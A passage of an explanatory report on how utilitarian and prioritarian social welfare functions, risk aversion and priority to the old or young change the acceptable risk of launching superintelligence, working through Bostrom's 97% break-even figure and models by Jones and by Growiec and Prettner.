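# How risk attitudes in social welfare functions change the case for accelerating AI

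## What is the gamble, and how does a social welfare function judge it?

A social welfare function is a rule that ranks options by combining the well-being of everyone affected. Economists use these functions to compare taxes, health programmes and safety rules, which help some people, harm others and usually have uncertain effects. The functions are now also used in the debate over how fast to develop advanced AI. Many participants in that debate expect superintelligence, roughly AI that surpasses humans in all areas, to bring cures for most diseases and perhaps an end to ageing. Many also think it could kill everyone. If both outcomes are possible, developing superintelligence is a gamble, and whether it looks worth taking depends on the odds and on the social welfare function that combines them with the stakes.

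The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) put numbers on this gamble in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. On his figures, launching superintelligence at once would raise the life expectancy of people now alive as long as the chance of its killing them all was below about 97%. That threshold depends on one particular way of adding up the possible outcomes.

### Adding up well-being

The usual framework, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* (2025) presents it, starts by giving each person a number for how well their life goes in each possible outcome. These numbers must show whether one person is better off than another and whether one person's gain is larger than another's loss. Without such comparisons, neither of the two main functions is well defined.

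The simpler function is the utilitarian one, which adds the numbers and ranks the outcome with the larger total higher. Prioritarianism, the view that a benefit counts for more the worse off its recipient is, applies a concave function to each number before adding. The concave functions used here always rise, but each further unit adds less than the one before. With the square root, for example, raising a person from 0 to 25 adds 5 to the total, while raising them from 25 to 50 adds only about 2.1.

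Prioritarianism is a family of rules, and two of them can disagree about the same case if one uses a more sharply curved function than the other. The philosopher Thomas Nagel imagined a parent choosing between a city, where a seriously ill child could get treatment, and a suburb, which would suit a healthy sibling. Derek Parfit later attached numbers to the case. The healthy child gets 20 in the city and 25 in the suburb, and the ill child gets 10 in the city and 9 in the suburb. The totals are 30 for the city and 34 for the suburb, so a utilitarian chooses the suburb. A prioritarian gives extra weight to the ill child, but not always enough to choose the city. The suburb still scores higher under the square root (8.0 against 7.6) and under the logarithm, which curves more sharply. The city scores higher under a still sharper curve, such as minus one divided by well-being, but only just.

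### When the outcome is uncertain

Policies have uncertain results, so a welfare function also needs a way to handle probability. The standard method is to calculate the expected value by multiplying the value of each possible result by its probability and adding the products. A coin toss that gives a person 80 on heads and 20 on tails has an expected value of 50. Life expectancy is also an expected value. It is the average of the ages at which a person might die, weighted by probability.

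A gamble with several possible outcomes for several people raises a question of order that does not arise for one person. The Stanford Encyclopedia illustrates it with two people, Carlie and Dave, and two equally likely states of the world, heads and tails.

| Option | Person | Heads | Tails | Expected well-being |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble | Carlie | 80 | 20 | 50 |
| Gamble | Dave | 20 | 80 | 50 |
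| Safe option | Carlie | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Safe option | Dave | 50 | 50 | 50 |

A utilitarian is indifferent between the options, since the total is 100 whatever happens. A prioritarian has to decide when to apply the concave function. An ex ante prioritarian calculates each person's expected well-being before the coin lands, then applies the function and adds the results. Carlie and Dave each expect 50 under both options, so with the square root as the function, both options score 14.1. An ex post prioritarian scores the final distribution in each possible outcome, then averages those scores. Under the gamble, one person ends up with 80 and the other with 20 whichever way the coin lands, so the average score is 13.4. The safe option scores 14.1, so an ex post prioritarian prefers it.

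With the same curve and the same numbers, we therefore get a tie or a clear preference depending on whether we average over outcomes before or after applying the curve. The order makes no difference for a plain sum, so a utilitarian can ignore the issue.

In the table's gamble, good luck for Carlie is bad luck for Dave. The AI gamble is different. In the simple version of the story, launching superintelligence either makes everyone better off or kills everyone, and in both outcomes nobody ends up worse off than anybody else.

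### Whose well-being counts

A social welfare function must also specify whose well-being counts, and Bostrom distinguishes two views on this. What he calls a person-affecting view counts only the interests of people who already exist, though philosophers also use the term for several subtler positions. An impersonal view includes the well-being of possible future people, even those who will exist only if the present generation makes certain choices. The two views differ most over human extinction. The person-affecting view counts only the remaining years lost by people alive at the time, while the impersonal view adds the loss of every generation that would have followed. The impersonal view is also harder to formalise, because the number of people varies between outcomes and the function needs a further rule for comparing populations of different sizes. This problem does not arise on the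 person-affecting view, where the same people appear in every outcome, some with long futures and some with none. Bostrom's calculation takes the person-affecting view. He defends this as a way to find out what follows from a position that many people take seriously, without arguing that the position is correct.

### The standard case

Suppose that without superintelligence the average person has 40 more years to live. Bostrom gets this figure by subtracting the median age of the world's population, a little over 30, from the global life expectancy at birth, roughly 73 years, and rounding. Suppose also that a successful launch leads to medicine that stops ageing, so that everyone keeps the death rate of a healthy person in their early twenties in a rich country, which is between 0.05% and 0.08% a year. At a constant 0.07% a year, the average person would live about another 1,400 years, and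 most deaths would be from accidents and other external causes. Bostrom regards the 1,400-year figure as conservative, because superintelligence might make accidents and infections rarer too.

Now let *x* be the probability that the launch kills everyone at once. Launching gives each person 1,400 years with probability 1 − *x* and nothing with probability *x*. It raises life expectancy if and only if

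(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40.

Dividing by 1,400 gives 1 − *x* > 1/35, or *x* below about 97.1%. The gamble breaks even at a 1-in-35 chance of success.

A more general formula lets the death rates and the quality of life vary. If a person faces a constant yearly risk of death *m*, the chance of surviving *t* years is e^(−*mt*), and adding up those chances over all future years gives a life expectancy of 1/*m*. Write *m*₀ for the death rate without superintelligence (1/40, or 2.5% a year) and *m*₁ for the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400). Let *q*₀ and *q*₁ be positive weights for how good a year of life is before and after. A person's expected quality-adjusted years are then *q*₀/*m*₀ without a launch and (1 − *x*) × *q*₁/*m*₁ with one. The launch comes out ahead when the second quantity is larger, which rearranges to

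*x* < 1 − (*q*₀*m*₁)/(*q*₁*m*₀).

The right-hand side is this rule's acceptable-risk threshold, the highest probability of catastrophe at which the rule still ranks launching above never launching. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives this threshold for several cases, including one in which AI medicine adds only 20 years to the average life.

| Remaining years after a successful launch | Life equally good | Life twice as good | Life ten times as good |
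|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 | 97.1% | 98.6% | 99.7% |
| 60 | 33.3% | 66.7% | 93.3% |

The formula depends only on the value of a successful launch divided by the value of what people already have. In the standard case this ratio is 35, which is so large that raising it further hardly matters. Multiplying it by ten moves the threshold by less than three percentage points. Readers who find 1,400 years arbitrary can use a million instead and get a threshold just short of 100%. Reducing the value of a successful launch has a much larger effect, as the second row shows, and so does improving the alternative. If ordinary medicine were going to give everyone 200 more years without superintelligence, the threshold would fall to about 86%, and at 700 years it would be 50%. Anything that shrinks the effective ratio, including a rule that gives less weight to very long lives, can therefore lower the threshold.

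From here on, this report uses a slightly starker version of Bostrom's case. Without advanced AI, everyone has exactly 40 more years. With it, either everyone gets exactly 1,400 years or everyone dies at once. A certain 40 years and an average of 40 years have the same value under a plain sum but different values under a curved function. A curved function also makes it matter whether we count a person's remaining years or their whole life, because the years already lived cancel out of a plain sum but not out of a curved one.

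### Surgery or roulette

Opponents of rapid development often compare it to Russian roulette. In *Building Superintelligence Is Riskier Than Russian Roulette*, Hunt and Yampolskiy (2023) argue that nobody could control an AI able to improve itself, because people could not explain or reliably predict its choices and so could not check that its plans were safe. They think building even a "safer" AI means playing Russian roulette "with a live round in almost every chamber". They conclude that there is no hurry to develop superintelligence and that pausing would be wiser.

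Bostrom thinks the comparison with roulette is misleading and compares the gamble to heart surgery instead. A patient with advanced coronary artery disease can expect to live several more months, with a small daily risk of a fatal heart attack that adds up over time. Bypass surgery carries a much higher risk of death on the day but offers many years of better health if it works. Unlike someone who declines to play roulette, a patient who declines surgery still dies, from the disease. Bostrom claims that people now alive are in the patient's position. About 170,000 of them die every day from disease, ageing and other causes, and everyone else will follow within decades. *How many people die and how many are born each year?* (Ritchie and Mathieu, 2023) gives a similar figure of 63 million deaths in 2025, or about 173,000 a day. Bostrom adds that civilisation already faces some risk of destruction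 from other sources, and that this risk looks likely to grow as other powerful technologies arrive.

Greater pessimism about the odds can't fully explain why Hunt and Yampolskiy disagree with Bostrom. If "almost every chamber" means five out of six, the risk of death is 83%, which is still well within Bostrom's threshold. The two sides are also measuring different things. Hunt and Yampolskiy appeal to Toby Ord's argument that decisions about such risks must take in humanity's entire likely future, which could run to billions of years. By that impersonal standard, the surgery comparison looks much weaker, because each living person resembles the heart patient but humanity as a whole does not. Ritchie and Mathieu also count 132 million births in 2025, more than twice the number of deaths. The surgical analogy assumes that only people who are already alive matter, so it cannot serve as an argument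 for that view.

The death figures also show that the model simplifies mortality. A constant yearly death rate of 2.5%, applied to 8.2 billion people, implies about 205 million deaths in the first year, more than three times the real number. In reality, most people have a low risk of dying now, and that risk rises later. The simplification doesn't distort the choice between launching now and never launching, which depends only on the average length of life, but it matters more when deciding how long to wait.

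### What the figure leaves out

The model has two options and, after a launch, two possible results. It leaves out the option of waiting while safety research lowers the risk, which Bostrom adds later in his paper. It also leaves out outcomes worse than death, since it assumes positive quality weights, and outcomes in which only a few people get the long lives. It gives no weight to many living people's wish that their grandchildren, or humanity in general, carry on after them. Bostrom also sets aside considerations he calls "arcane", including the moral status of digital minds and the possibility that the world is a simulation.

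The test also does not account for how deaths are distributed. Bostrom notes that the probability of doom can also stand for the expected fraction of humanity that dies. A launch that would certainly kill 97% of people and give the surviving 3% 1,400 years each yields an average of 42 years per person. That is slightly more than 40, so this launch also passes the test, with the same score as one that has a 97% chance of killing everybody. Most people would want to judge the two differently, and many would reject both.

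Some readers, including Häggström, have taken *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he calls abhorrent in present circumstances. The label on its table of thresholds, "Acceptable AI-risk", encourages this reading. Replying to a critic online, Bostrom wrote that the simple model was never meant to show that a 97% risk is "acceptable", and that putting it that way could badly mislead. He said the model shows only that, under the stated assumptions, launching raises life expectancy as long as the risk is below that break-even point. The online version of the paper opens with a similar warning against "fixating too much on all the specific numbers", and the paper denies that its analysis supports any particular policy on its own.

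That reply seems right, but it leaves open what risk would be acceptable. A break-even point for life expectancy determines what society should do only if society ought to maximise total expected years of life, which is a substantive position about risk. It amounts to ranking options by a risk-neutral sum, which values 1,400 years 35 times as much as 40 years, gives everyone's years equal weight, and weights each outcome by its probability. The following sections change these assumptions one at a time. They keep the 40 and 1,400 years fixed, so any change in the threshold comes from the rule and not from a different forecast about AI.

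## How far does diminishing value within a life lower the acceptable risk?

Bostrom's 97% threshold assumes that 1,400 more years of life are 35 times as good as 40, but few people choose as if that were true. Bostrom points out that most would refuse a coin flip that doubled their remaining lifespan on heads and killed them on tails, even with $10,000 or an extra year of life added to the prize. One explanation is that each further year adds less value to a life than the year before. Economists usually assume something similar about money, since an extra thousand dollars helps someone living on ten thousand more than someone living on a million.

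If extra life-years and extra consumption are worth less to a person the more they already have, that person will be less willing to risk what they have for a chance of much more. This effect is separate from any priority for people who are worse off. At the rates health economists usually estimate, the diminishing value of life-years barely lowers the maximum acceptable risk from AI. The diminishing value of consumption can cut it to a few per cent, but only if AI's main benefit is wealth.

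### Curving the value of life-years

The usual way to model diminishing value is a function with one adjustable number, the curvature γ. If a person has *L* years left, the value of those years is

*u*(*L*) = *L*^(1−γ) / (1 − γ), for γ from 0 up to but not including 1.

A higher γ means that extra years lose value faster. At γ = 0 the function is the plain sum of the previous section, and at γ = 0.5 it is twice the square root. Immediate death leaves zero years and has a value of zero. In the standard case, launching is therefore better when (1 − *x*) × 1,400^(1−γ) is larger than 40^(1−γ), which gives a threshold of

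*x* < 1 − (1/35)^(1−γ).

The coin flip illustrates what each value of γ means. A person with 40 years left dies at once on tails, and the middle column below shows how many years they would need to get on heads to accept the flip.

| γ | Years needed on heads | Acceptable-risk threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 97.1% |
| 0.15 | 90 | 95.1% |
| 0.26 | 102 | 92.8% |
| 0.35 | 116 | 90.1% |
| 0.5 | 160 | 83.1% |
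| 0.9 | about 41,000 | 29.9% |

Bostrom's main value for the curvature γ is 0.26, with 0.15 and 0.35 as low and high alternatives. He takes these from health economics, where studies typically find that the value of a span of life rises with its length raised to a power between 0.65 and 0.85. Anywhere in that range, the highest acceptable risk in the standard case stays at 90% or more. A γ of 0.26 reduces the ratio between the values of the two lives from 35 to about 14, which is still large. The highest acceptable risk falls to 50% when γ is about 0.8.

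These thresholds rely on extending a curve fitted to ordinary lifespans far beyond its range, since nobody has ever had to choose between 40 years and 1,400. They also assume that a successful launch is certain to bring the long lives. Suppose success has only a one in ten chance of bringing 1,400 years and otherwise leaves everyone with 40. The plain sum still gives a threshold of 77%, but γ = 0.26 lowers it to 56%, a larger drop than when the long lives are certain.

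### Bostrom's own curved model

Bostrom applies γ to years of life adjusted for time and quality, which total far fewer than 1,400. His model discounts future years at 3% a year simply because they are in the future, and it treats life after a successful launch as twice as good as life now. The average person can then expect about 18 adjusted years without superintelligence and 65 with it.

Discounting lowers the acceptable risk more than the curvature parameter γ does. With constant death rates, as in his model, a 3% discount rate lowers the risk at which launching now is only as good as never launching from 97% to about 44%. Doubling the quality of life raises it to 72%, and then setting γ to 0.26 lowers it to 61%.

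He mainly studies when to launch, given that safety research lowers the risk over time. He finds that with curvature, immediate launch is best in fewer cases and the waits in others are longer, but the risk at launch falls only somewhat. He concludes that "even substantial risk aversion does not radically alter the overall picture". He also checks an exponential curve, which levels off at a maximum value. It gives broadly similar dates, though it can imply much more caution when the prize is very large.

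That conclusion is fair for the values he tried, but calling them "substantial" is generous. His highest γ is 0.35, and someone with that curvature would still give up a certain 40 years of life for an even chance of 116 years or immediate death. Many people would probably refuse that gamble. What value of γ is reasonable, and who should choose it, is a separate dispute.

### Where the formula breaks down

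As γ approaches 1, the threshold falls towards zero. At γ = 0.99 it is about 3.5%. At γ = 1 the value of a remaining life is the logarithm of its length, which falls to minus infinity as the length approaches zero. The value also falls without limit when γ is above 1. So when γ is 1 or more, any chance of immediate death, even one in a billion, outweighs any possible gain. Every real option carries some risk of dying today, so every option would score minus infinity and the function could not rank them.

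The trouble comes from scoring death as zero remaining years. Someone who dies at 33 has still had 33 years of life. Bostrom's figures imply an average person of about that age, who would otherwise live to 73. Applying the curve to whole lives means comparing a certain 73 years with a gamble between 33 and 1,433, and the threshold becomes

*x* < 1 − [*u*(73) − *u*(33)] / [*u*(1,433) − *u*(33)].

| γ | Counting remaining years | Counting the whole life |
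|---|---|---|
| 0.26 | 93% | 95% |
| 0.5 | 83% | 91% |
| 0.9 | 30% | 82% |
| 1 | no risk acceptable | 79% |
| 2 | no risk acceptable | 44% |
| 3 | no risk acceptable | 20% |

Whether we count life-years from birth or from now makes little difference at γ = 0.26 but an enormous difference at 0.9. Both methods have awkward implications. Counting whole lives makes an extra year worth less to a 60-year-old than to a 20-year-old only because the 60-year-old has already lived longer. Counting only remaining years avoids this, but makes immediate death infinitely bad once γ reaches 1. High curvature over life-years is a serious reason for caution under both methods, but only the second can rule out accepting any risk of immediate death.

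### Wealth instead of years

Economists often work with γ = 2 and get sensible answers, because they apply the curve to consumption. The economist Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, a paper that appeared in a journal in 2024, asks how much risk of extinction society should accept in return for faster growth. He gives each year of life a value that depends on consumption *c* in that year:

*u*(*c*) = *ū* + *c*^(1−γ) / (1 − γ), or *ū* + log *c* when γ = 1.

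Death has a value of zero, and the constant *ū* makes being alive better than being dead. Total value is the discounted sum of each year's value.

In Jones's first model, society decides how many years to run a powerful AI. Each year of use raises consumption by *g*, set at 10%, and carries a probability δ of ending the world. To keep the mathematics simple, Jones assumes that all the growth and risk arrive at once and that survivors keep the higher consumption permanently. Running the AI for *T* years multiplies consumption by e^(*gT*), and the world survives with probability e^(−δ*T*).

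The best stopping point depends on how much a year of life is worth compared with a year's consumption. Jones writes this ratio as *v*(*c*) = *u*(*c*) / (*u*′(*c*) × *c*), where *u*′(*c*) is the value of a little more consumption. Running the AI slightly longer costs δ × *v*(*c*) in expected lost life and brings a gain of *g*. Society should therefore continue until the two are equal, which happens when

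*v*(*c*) = *g*/δ.

The size of the population and the discount rate drop out, because they scale the gain and the loss equally.

For the United States, Jones puts a year of life at about $250,000 and yearly consumption per person at about $40,000, so *v*, the ratio of the two, is roughly 6 today. If the yearly risk is 1%, *g*/δ is 10, and the AI should run until people are rich enough for *v* to reach 10. With log utility, *v* equals 6 + log *c*, where *c* is consumption relative to today's, so consumption has to grow by a factor of e⁴, or about 55. At γ = 2, *v* equals 7*c* − 1 and reaches 10 once consumption has risen by 57%.

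| γ | Consumption multiplied by | Years of AI use | Total extinction risk accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (log utility) | 55 | 40 | 33% |
| 2 | 1.57 | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 1.27 | 2.4 | 2% |

For comparison, SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research, notes that US output per person doubled over the past 40 years.

If the yearly risk is 2%, *g*/δ is 5. A year of life is already worth more than that, so Jones's rule is never to switch the AI on, whatever the value of γ. The cutoff is a yearly risk of 10%/6, or about 1.7%. Just below it, at 1.6%, the rule allows only two and a half years of use even with log utility, for a total risk of about 4%. The one-in-three figure therefore depends heavily on the assumed yearly risk, and Jones says he made up the yearly risks to illustrate the trade-off. The contrast between the rows is more robust. Going from γ = 1 to γ = 2 cuts the accepted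 risk to about an eighth of its level, with no change in the facts about AI.

### The ceiling on what wealth can buy

Unlike log utility, utility with γ above 1 has a ceiling. The consumption term is negative and shrinks towards zero as people get richer, so the value of a year approaches *ū* but never passes it. With γ = 2 and Jones's value of life, a year at today's US consumption has a value of 6 and the ceiling is 7, so infinite wealth would make a year of life only one-sixth better. With γ = 3, the ceiling is 6.5 and the possible improvement is one-twelfth.

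Jones's second model shows how diminishing value within a life affects a choice like Bostrom's, where society either launches AI at a one-off risk or never launches it. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and people die at a rate of 1% a year, which gives a life expectancy of 100 years. With AI, consumption either grows by 10% a year or becomes infinite immediately. The death rate either stays the same or halves, which raises life expectancy to 200 years. Welfare is the discounted sum of the utility of everyone alive at each time, including people born later. The table shows the acceptable-risk thresholds.

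| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth, mortality halved | Infinite consumption, mortality halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 27% |

The 7.1% can be checked by hand. If people would otherwise stay at today's consumption forever, infinite wealth would raise the value of each year from 6 to 7, and the threshold would be 1 − 6/7, or about 14%. But ordinary growth of 2% a year would provide half of that improvement anyway, after discounting, which halves the threshold to about 7.1%. At γ = 3, ordinary growth provides two-thirds of the improvement.

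With log utility or anything less curved, the risk threshold for infinite consumption is 100%, so any chance of survival is enough to justify taking the risk. Jones finds this unappealing and notes that much of economics uses values of γ above 1, which make utility more curved than log.

The ceiling may not be fixed, because it depends on what money can buy. Houlden (2024), a summary of Jones's paper for non-economists, relays the economist Philip Trammell's point that someone with unlimited wealth today can probably live better than someone with unlimited wealth a thousand years ago, because medicines and other products have been invented since. New products may therefore raise the ceiling. If AI led to products that doubled the ceiling at γ = 2, and nothing else would, the threshold for infinite consumption would rise from 7% to about 54%.

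Jones's numbers also apply better to people at roughly US living standards than to the world as a whole. He observes that poorer people should be more willing to gamble, because extra consumption benefits them more. At γ = 2, someone on half the US average values a year of life at 2.5 years of consumption and would accept a yearly risk of up to 4% in the first model, compared with 1.7% for the average American. But the value of a year of life falls to zero at one-seventh of US consumption, or about $5,700, and at γ = 3 it reaches zero at about $11,000. Below those levels, the function implies that being alive is worse than being dead, which is plainly wrong for a large part of humanity.

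### Why longer life escapes the ceiling

At γ = 2 and γ = 3, halving mortality raises Jones's thresholds far more than infinite consumption does. At γ = 2 and 10% growth, halving mortality raises the threshold from 4.9% to 29%. Jones explains that lower mortality is "in the same units" as the risk of extinction. A person who faces a yearly death rate *m* and a yearly extinction risk δ survives *T* years with probability e^(−(*m*+δ)*T*), so survival depends only on the sum of the two risks. *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) reaches a similar result for the whole population, where the discount rate is the individual death rate plus the extinction risk, minus the birth rate. Accepting a risk of extinction in exchange for lower mortality means trading one chance of dying for another, and the curve over consumption doesn't affect that trade.

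Suppose everyone is already so rich that more consumption adds nothing. In Jones's second model, the weight on future years falls by 2% a year, half from mortality and half from discounting net of births, so the whole future is worth 1/0.02, or 50, years at full value. Halving mortality lowers the rate to 1.5% and raises the total to about 67 years. The threshold for acceptable risk is therefore 1 − 50/67, or 25%, and higher curvature cannot lower it further. The few extra percentage points in the table come from consumption.

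Discounting keeps this figure down. Jones also describes a population with no discounting, in which the same number of people are born each year and live for a fixed time. Doubling their lifespans would justify a risk of up to 50%, the same as Bostrom's formula gives for a ratio of 2. At Bostrom's ratio of 35, the acceptable risk is again 97%, whatever the value of γ, because consumption does not change and cancels out. Jones's own thresholds pass 90% when he combines halved mortality with very little discounting.

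The low thresholds in *The A.I. Dilemma* therefore don't answer Bostrom's argument, because his gamble is about years of life. They do count against accepting a large risk of extinction for economic growth alone. Someone who accepts γ = 2 for consumption has to base the case for speed almost entirely on the claim that superintelligence would greatly extend people's lives through medicine.

### How much is a year of life worth?

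Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, get far stricter results than Jones. They ask how much risk a benevolent planner would accept from an AI that takes over the economy and either serves human welfare or wipes people out. They consider both a chance of immediate extinction and a certain extinction that comes later. They test four values of γ (their θ) and a range of growth and discount rates. In their main example, AI raises growth from 1.75% to 30% a year and the discount rate is 3%.

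| γ | Highest acceptable chance of immediate extinction | Earliest acceptable date for certain extinction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | anything short of certainty | 20 years after takeover |
| 1 | 45% | 42 years |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 196 years |
| 2 | 0.001% | 379 years |

Discounting links the two columns. At 3% a year, everything after year 196 carries about 0.28% of the total weight, so losing it is about as bad as a 0.28% chance of losing everything now. Growiec and Prettner prefer γ = 1.5 and conclude that a planner with realistic risk aversion would avoid such an AI in nearly all scenarios unless it was almost completely safe.

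Their threshold at γ = 2 is more than 4,000 times lower than Jones's 4.9%, even though they assume much faster growth. The main reason is that they place a much higher value on being alive. They set utility to zero at a subsistence level of consumption, and their published thresholds imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that level. A year of life is then worth about 11 years of consumption at γ = 1, about 430 at γ = 1.5 and about 47,000 at γ = 2. At US consumption levels, a year of life is worth $17 million at γ = 1.5 and nearly $2 billion at γ = 2, compared with the $250,000 that Jones uses.

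Putting Jones's ratio of 6 into Growiec and Prettner's main example changes the thresholds to 59% at γ = 1, 16% at γ = 1.5 and 8% at γ = 2. Higher curvature still lowers the threshold substantially, but the near-zero tolerance disappears. Their strictest results therefore depend on an implausibly high value of life at least as much as on risk aversion. Growiec and Prettner urge caution about their results, partly because one parameter in their model determines both how people spread consumption over time and how they feel about extinction. They also leave longer individual lives out of the main calculation.

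Another of their results is easier to defend because it uses log utility, under which their value of life is closer to Jones's. The planner who would accept a 45% risk rather than go without AI would also give up 87.5% of consumption every year, forever, to remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction. A planner can therefore accept a high risk to launch AI and still be willing to give up a great deal of consumption to make the launch safer.

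*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan 2026) models an AI company that divides its computing power between customers, stronger models and safety research. In one scenario, the company does its safety research first and then develops the AI at the usual pace. This cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 8%, if safety research is just productive enough for the plan to work, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services. Gan does not put these two figures on a common scale, but deciding whether to accept the remaining 8% requires some such conversion. At γ = 2, an 8% risk is above Jones's threshold for an AI that brings only 10% growth, and well below his threshold for one that also halves mortality.

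## Does giving priority to the worse off favour speed?

Giving priority to the worse off goes beyond the diminishing value discussed in the previous section. Bostrom illustrates the difference with a hundred-dollar bill. A poor person usually benefits more from it than a rich person does, which is an example of diminishing value. But a rich person who has run out of cash and needs a taxi home might benefit just as much, and a prioritarian would still rather give the bill to the poor person.

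Bostrom argues that giving priority to the worse off strengthens the case for launching superintelligence soon, because people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose if the launch goes wrong and less time to wait for it to become safer. His argument is strongest on how long to delay a launch, provided that everyone would share the benefits. Priority makes little difference to the choice between launching now and never launching. If the benefits would not reach the poor, priority can greatly lower the acceptable risk.

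### Why the standard case stays at 97%

Bostrom does not commit himself to a formula, but his argument fits ex ante prioritarianism, which applies a concave function *g* to each person's expected well-being. Adler (2025), in *Risk, Death, and Well-Being*, gives a formula for the score. For *N* people with expected well-being *V*₁, *V*₂ and so on, it is

*W* = *g*(*V*₁) + *g*(*V*₂) + … + *g*(*V*_N).

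Suppose everyone faces the same prospect, so that each person's expected well-being is *A* with a launch and *B* without one. The two scores are then *N* × *g*(*A*) and *N* × *g*(*B*). Because *g* always rises, the launch scores higher exactly when *A* is larger than *B*. The plain sum compares *N* × *A* with *N* × *B*, so it favours the launch under the same condition.

In the standard case, *A* is 1,400 × (1 − *x*) and *B* is 40, so the acceptable-risk threshold stays at 97.1% for every possible *g*, including the logarithm. The logarithm ruled out any risk of immediate death when it was applied to the years each person has left in each outcome. Here it is applied to each person's expected years, which stay above zero unless death is certain. If extra years also lose value within each life, at Bostrom's rate of γ = 0.26, the threshold is 92.8%, and giving priority to the worse off does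 not change that figure either.

Ex ante priority can therefore change the answer only when some people can expect to do better than others. Adler and Treich (2016), in *Consumption, Risk and Prioritarianism*, found the same thing in a problem unrelated to AI, in which a planner divides a cake of unknown size between people who eat now and people who eat later. Under standard assumptions about risk, a utilitarian planner leaves the later group a buffer large enough that they can expect to be better off. An ex ante prioritarian then moves some cake back to the first group. Under a different assumption about risk, the buffer leaves both groups with equal expectations, and the prioritarian divides the cake as the utilitarian does. Adler and Treich conclude that this form of concern for equity means less concern for the risky future. The ex ante prioritarian is averse to unequal expectations,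 which is different from being averse to risk.

### Who has less to lose

Many people have more or fewer than the 40 years left assumed so far, and those with fewer years could accept more risk. A launch would raise the life expectancy of a 75-year-old with five years left if the risk of catastrophe were below 99.6%. For a 10-year-old with 70 years left, the limit is 95%. Poverty and illness have a similar effect to old age, because someone whose present life is half as good as other people's loses half as much in a catastrophe.

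People differ even more over how long to wait. In Bostrom's timing model, each person faces a constant yearly risk of death until the launch, while safety research removes a fixed share of the remaining AI risk each year. Suppose launching today would carry a 60% risk and research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. The 10-year-old's life expectancy is then highest if the launch comes in about 16 years, when the risk has fallen to 11%, while the 75-year-old's is highest if it comes today.

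A prioritarian who regards the old, the sick and the poor as worse off gives their interests extra weight, which moves the best date for society towards the one that suits them. Bostrom concludes that there is a prioritarian case for going faster than his other models suggest.

Bostrom is considering only narrow self-interest here. An old person might prefer a later launch for the sake of a grandchild, but a young person might prefer an earlier one for the sake of a parent or grandparent, and he expects these concerns roughly to cancel out. He adds that if the worse off had priority, these concerns would slightly favour delay, because the extra weight given to old people's interests would extend to the people they love, who are mostly younger.

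### Four ways of counting years

To give priority to the worse off, we have to decide who they are, and age makes this difficult. A 75-year-old has little time left but has already had a long life. Bostrom considers four ways to count years of life when judging how well off a person is.

| What makes a person better off | Who gets priority | Effect on the best launch date |
|---|---|---|
| More years still to come | The old | Earlier |
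| More years already lived | The young | Later |
| A longer life in total | People whose lives will be short | Earlier in rich countries, unclear in poor ones |
| Reaching about 70, with little value in later years (the "full cup") | The young | Considerably later |

He rejects counting years already lived, and he rejects the full cup. These are the two that favour delay.

Bostrom argues against counting years already lived. He describes a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old with the same genetic condition. Both will die at 30 without a treatment and would live to 50 with it, but there is only one dose. Bostrom finds it implausible that merely having lived fewer years so far gives the 10-year-old the stronger claim. He thinks the claims are equal, or that the 20-year-old's is stronger.

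The example is an objection to that way of counting, but it doesn't show that the young never deserve priority. *Fair innings?* (Adler, Ferranna and colleagues, 2021) discusses a case in which one drug could give ten more years to either a 20-year-old or a 70-year-old. Many people would give it to the 20-year-old, who would otherwise have a much shorter life. Counting total years of life explains both reactions. Bostrom's two patients would both die at 30, so their claims are equal, whereas without the drug one person would die at 20 and the other at 70.

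If priority depends on total years lived, the worse off are those whose lives will be shorter. Bostrom expects medical progress to give today's children in rich countries longer lives than today's old people. He projects the shortest total lifespans for people now around 80, because anyone much older has already outlived the average. Since far more people are under 80 than over it, younger people generally have longer projected lifespans, and priority shifts weight towards the old. High infant mortality complicates the pattern in poor countries, and he leaves the result open.

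Adler and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion to Bostrom about age. They compare an older and a younger person who have the same income and the same risk of death at each age. The older person has the longer expected lifespan, having already survived years that the younger one might not. Adler and colleagues prove that any ex ante prioritarian will put relatively more weight on protecting the younger person than a utilitarian would. Ferranna, Hammitt and Adler likewise count the young among the worst-off people in the population when comparing whole lives. The disagreement arises because Bostrom projects future medical progress, while the comparison by Adler and colleagues leaves it out.

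The acceptable risk depends most on whether years beyond a certain age still have value. Suppose years after 70 have none. A 10-year-old who would otherwise live to 80 then gains nothing from 1,400 more years and could lose 60 valuable ones, while a 75-year-old has nothing to gain or lose. Longer life alone therefore justifies no risk. If a successful launch also made each year twice as good, the acceptable risk would rise to 50%, with or without priority to the worse off.

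Bostrom thinks people find the full cup attractive because old age now brings illness, loneliness and loss of independence, which a successful launch might remove. He also cites a 1998 study by Tsevat and colleagues of hospital patients aged 80 and over. More than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health, and those still alive a year later would give up even less. This is good evidence that very old people value another year, even in poor health. It is weak evidence about whether the thousandth year of a life would be worth as much as the fiftieth, so it counts against a sharp cutoff at 70 more than against a gradual decline in value.

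In all four versions, Bostrom weights people by how well off they are or can expect to be if nobody launches superintelligence. He sets these weights before anyone knows how the gamble turns out, so his weighting is ex ante in form. It closely resembles a formula that Adler and colleagues derive for small changes in risk. In that formula, the social value of slightly lowering a person's risk of death is the gain in their expected lifetime well-being multiplied by *g*′(*V*), the slope of the concave function at the well-being they could already expect. The slope is steeper at lower levels of well-being, so people with worse prospects get a larger multiplier.

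But launching superintelligence could change a person's expected lifespan by decades or centuries, and a change that large also changes the slope. Weights based only on default prospects can therefore give a different, and sometimes opposite, answer from the full ex ante rule.

### Ten-year-olds and 75-year-olds

Consider a population with two groups of equal size, aged 10 and 75. Without advanced AI, everyone lives to exactly 80. With it, either everyone lives another 1,400 years or everyone dies immediately.

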